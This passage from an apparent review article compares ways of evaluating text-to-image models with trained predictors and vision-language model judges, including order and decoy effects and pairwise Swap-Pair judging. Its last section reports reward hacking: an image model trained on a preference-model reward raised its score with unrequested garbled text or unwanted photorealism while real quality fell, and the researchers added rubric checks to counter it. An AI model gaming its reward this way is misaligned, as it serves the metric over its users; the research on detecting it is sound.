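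Some of the remaining gap may be due to the people. Even a perfect predictor can't match the random part of a panel's scores. If one person's marks have a reliability of $\rho$ and the score is an average over $n$ people, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could expect is about

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

If reliability is 0.4, which is plausible for loosely defined marks, this limit is 0.82 for three annotators, 0.94 for 12 and 0.96 for 16. RichHF-18K has only three annotators per image, so ImageDoctor's 0.799 for prompt following may be close to the limit, and its 0.662 for aesthetics could be partly due to annotators' differing tastes. This explanation is less convincing for Q-Eval-100K, which has at least 12 marks per test item, because a perfect predictor would do noticeably worse on quality than on alignment only if annotators disagreed greatly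 about quality.

Predictors are much better at ranking image models than single images, because random errors cancel out when scores are averaged. On Q-Eval-100K, the correlations between models' predicted and human average scores were 0.943 for visual quality and 0.964 for alignment. On EvalMi-50K, they were 0.979 and 0.983. A company that only wants to rank models can therefore use a predictor that is often wrong about individual portraits. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference for one model's style, and the 24 models in EvalMi-50K differ so much in quality that most are easy to rank.

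These results also come from test images much like the training images. Wang and colleagues found that FGA-BLIP2, which was trained on EvalMuse-40K, correlated at only 0.676 with their own panel's ratings for prompt following, compared with 0.897 for the predictor they had trained on ratings from that panel. The newer predictor's larger base model may explain part of the difference, but a predictor also learns the rating habits of the panel it was trained on.

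The Q-Eval predictor also does worse on long prompts, and its correlation for alignment fell to 0.591 on those of more than 25 words. It took off too many points for small omissions that people hardly minded. The researchers had a language model shorten each long prompt to its main idea and split the details into up to three separate questions, then averaged the scores for the two parts. That raised the correlation to only 0.620. ByteDance's prompts mostly test several abilities at once, so this weakness could be more relevant to them than the overall correlation of 0.822.

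### Asking a general model

Training requires a panel's marks, an expense developers want to avoid. Eldesokey and colleagues also tested whether general models could follow their instructions for human annotators. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 and two much smaller open models, Molmo2-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B. The models answered yes-or-no questions, checked requested text word by word, and compared styles and landmarks with two reference images.

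For most factual skills, the models' scores correlated moderately to strongly with the human scores. Qwen-3.5 did about as well as GPT-5, so a company may not need an expensive model for such checks. The weaker results included counting, scenes with several objects and requested text, even though these have definite right answers. Agreement was low for camera terms, perhaps because people and models understand them differently. It was also low for aesthetic quality, for which the researchers suggest using a specialised predictor instead.

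Agreement on artefacts was also low, but this result doesn't measure how well vision-language models perform. They can't paint over faulty regions as the human annotators did, so the researchers used a separate detector, which its developers had trained on images from older generators. The human scores also varied little, since all four image models came close to a perfect 1, and even a good detector can have a low correlation when nearly every image gets almost the same score.

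The human scores came from only 43 prompts, so the results for individual skills are rough. They support Dong and colleagues on aesthetics but are inconclusive on structure. Models newer than GPT-5 may do better.

### A judge trained by artists

The judge in *Qwen-Image-Bench* combines a written rubric with training on human marks. Li, Hu and colleagues recruited 80 annotators with art-academy degrees in photography, directing or fine arts. At least three of them reviewed each image without knowing which model had made it. The researchers then trained Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, on more than 130,000 of these marked images to judge each of the benchmark's 56 narrow points separately. They argue that a judge trained on another AI model's marks will reproduce that model's biases.

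The table gives the Spearman correlations between the judge's rankings of the 18 image models and those of the human reviewers, who marked a separate set of images.

| Criterion | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Quality | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Aesthetics | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Real-world fidelity | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Creative generation | 0.92 | 0.90 |

This does not by itself refute the claim that automatic methods struggle with aesthetics, because the human reviewers ranked all 18 models in the same order on alignment and aesthetics. The judge's alignment ranking therefore matches the human aesthetics ranking exactly as well as it matches the human alignment ranking. A judge that could only recognise how capable a model is overall would get similar figures in every row. A better test would be whether the judge agrees with the artists about single images,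 or about pairs in which one image follows the prompt better and the other looks better.

Structure is even harder to check, because the reviewers didn't mark the 56 points one by one. The judge found clear anatomical defects in most of the relevant images from every model, yet the reviewers gave GPT Image 2 an average of 9.19 out of 10 for aesthetics, which includes human anatomy. Either the reviewers gave high overall marks despite many bad hands, or the judge reports defects that people don't see. The researchers could find out by asking the artists to check a few hundred of the hands that the judge rejected.

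Dong and colleagues' claim still holds for aesthetics when a developer asks a general model for a score without training it on human scores. Such training greatly reduces the problem, and in EvalMi-50K it almost removes it for aesthetics and structure combined. For structure alone, the best separate evidence is ImageDoctor's 0.711 on images from older models, which is respectable but well below its result for prompt following. The evidence does not yet justify relying on a model judge to find the few remaining malformed hands in the output of a 2026 image model.

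### One image or two?

In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general model judges images better when it chooses between two than when it marks each one separately. They measured accuracy as how often the judge favoured the image people had preferred. On generated images, Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy rose from 49.1% with marks to 60.5% with choices. Two other open models improved from 48.2% to 54.7% and from 50.7% to 61.9%. The gain was larger for edited images, with Qwen3-VL improving from 58.3% to 83.7% on one test.

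An accuracy of 49.1% is no better than tossing a coin, which suggests that the two images in many pairs got equal scores and that the researchers counted these ties as wrong. If so, part of the gain to 60.5% comes from breaking ties, as it does with human raters. An accuracy of 60.5% is still poor. VisionReward, the scoring program trained on human judgments, reached 66.4% on the same generated images without comparing them directly.

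The judge was also more consistent with itself when it chose between images than when it gave them marks. Across five runs on the same generated and edited images, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for choices and 0.73 for marks. These figures measure one judge's agreement with itself, so they can't be compared with figures for agreement between people. They also don't show whether the judge was right, because a judge that always chose the image on the left would be perfectly consistent.

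In pairs where people saw a clear winner, the judge chose the right image only 54.9% of the time when it was allowed to declare a tie, and it called nearly 40% of the pairs ties. When it had to choose, it was right 83.9% of the time. If its other answers stayed the same, it must have been right on about three quarters of the pairs it had called ties, so it could often pick the better image in those pairs. Li, Qu and colleagues therefore make the judge choose, repeat the question with the images in the other order, and record a tie only if the two answers conflict.

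Their best-known result is about rankings. The next table compares the human ranking of seven image-editing models on Arena with two automatic ones.

| Model | Human votes | AI marks | AI choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT Image 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Bagel | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Step1X-Edit | 7 | 5 | 6 |

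The squared differences from the human ranks add up to 36 for marks and 8 for choices, which gives Spearman correlations of 0.36 and 0.86. The gap is not decisive, because with only seven models the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from roughly −0.6 to 0.9 for marks and 0.3 to 1.0 for choices. The judges also differ. The marks come from GPT-4.1, and most were copied from other papers, while the choices come from Qwen3-VL. The accuracy figures are better evidence because they compare marks and choices from the same judge.

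The judge makes only overall choices, so the ranking, like ByteDance's Elo scores, doesn't show what a model is bad at. A developer could ask for a separate choice on each criterion, but these experiments don't show whether the judge would keep the criteria separate.

### One worse image can change the winner

Showing the judge all the candidates together, as ByteDance does with its experts, can make its choice unreliable, even if showing it two images works better than showing it one. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-VL-32B was shown three images of the same prompt and chose image A, which people also ranked first. When the researchers added a fourth image, made for a different prompt and rated 1.1 out of 10 by the same judge, it chose image B instead.

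A and B had not changed, so a sensible judge should have either stuck with A or switched to the new image. To measure how common this problem is, the researchers took sets of three images and added 50 different worse images, one at a time. The same judge had rated each added image at least a point below A and B, and had preferred both to it in direct comparisons. For five open models, the winner in 34% to 46% of the sets depended on which image was added.

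Some of that is instability, which they measured by repeating the test with 50 nearly identical copies of one worse image. The winner varied in 9% to 18% of the sets. The two tests differed by 22 to 31 percentage points, depending on the judge. A single worse image doesn't change the result that often. It changed the winner about as often as a plain grey square did, and finding the ones that mattered took up to 50 tries.

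Image order caused a more familiar problem. When the researchers shuffled groups of eight images from the same prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's top choice changed in 62.5% of the groups. Averaging its answers over eight different orders reduced this to 25%, but most of the effect of the added images remained.

Swap-Pair never shows the judge more than two images at once. It asks about each pair in both orders and adds up the log-odds for each image. Suppose the judge's real preference for image A is 0.5 in log-odds, but whichever image comes first gets a bonus of 1. A's log-odds are then 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. The bonus cancels out in the sum, which is 1, so A wins. Counting only the winner of each answer would have given a tie. Before counting wins, Swap-Pair removes any image if a rival beats it and everything it beats. Adding such an image therefore provably can't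 change the winner, as long as the judge's answers about the other pairs stay the same.

The next table compares ways of prompting Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column shows how highly people rated the images the model chose as best, where 0% means the same as a random image and 100% means the same as the image people rated highest.

| Way of asking | Questions for eight images | Favourite changes after shuffling | Gain in human ratings |
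|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 8 | 0% | 31.0% |
| All images together | 1 | 62.5% | 27.6% |
| All together, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Pairs in one order | 28 | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 0% | 38.0% |

Showing all the images together was the worst method by human ratings, even worse than marking each image separately. But Swap-Pair's advantage is modest in absolute terms. The best image for a prompt beat a random one by about 0.62 points on a five-point scale, so Swap-Pair gained about 0.24 points over a random choice and the single message about 0.17.

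A company that replaces ByteDance's experts with a model judge therefore shouldn't copy their screen of 24 images. The model could judge Seedream differently because a weak competitor had joined the test or because the images were in a different order. It would be safer to have the model mark one image at a time, or choose between two images, with each pair shown in both orders. For 24 images, comparing every pair takes 552 questions per prompt and criterion, while marking each image separately takes 24. Chang and colleagues measured which image wins, not how marks change, so the size of the effect on side-by-side marks is still unknown. Their experiment also doesn't show how strongly human experts react to the same images, although people are known to change their choices too when someone adds a worse option.

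### When the image model learns from the judge

Developers also use automatic scores as rewards when training image models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues at Arena trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from Arena's users, then used its scores as the only reward for training FLUX.2 [dev]. The scores kept rising, but the real quality of the images soon stopped improving and then fell.

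The image model had learned to raise the score without making the pictures better, sometimes by adding garbled text that nobody had asked for or by making images look like photographs when the prompt called for a cartoon. The judge also largely failed to detect missing objects, because a missing object, such as a pillow, decides too few votes for the judge to learn much about it.

The researchers therefore kept the preference model for general appeal and had a vision-language model answer about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt, such as whether each requested object is there. For prompts that leave little room for invention, the vision-language model also answers whether the image contains unwanted additions. If a detector finds one of the known tricks, the image loses any credit from the preference model. Images get no bonus for avoiding the tricks, because the image model could exploit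 that score too.

Human voters on Arena then placed the newly trained FLUX.2 [dev] 69 Elo points above the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons between the two. Those votes are much better evidence of improvement than a higher score from the judges used to train it. A company that trains with a model judge needs people, or at least a different judge, to measure the result.
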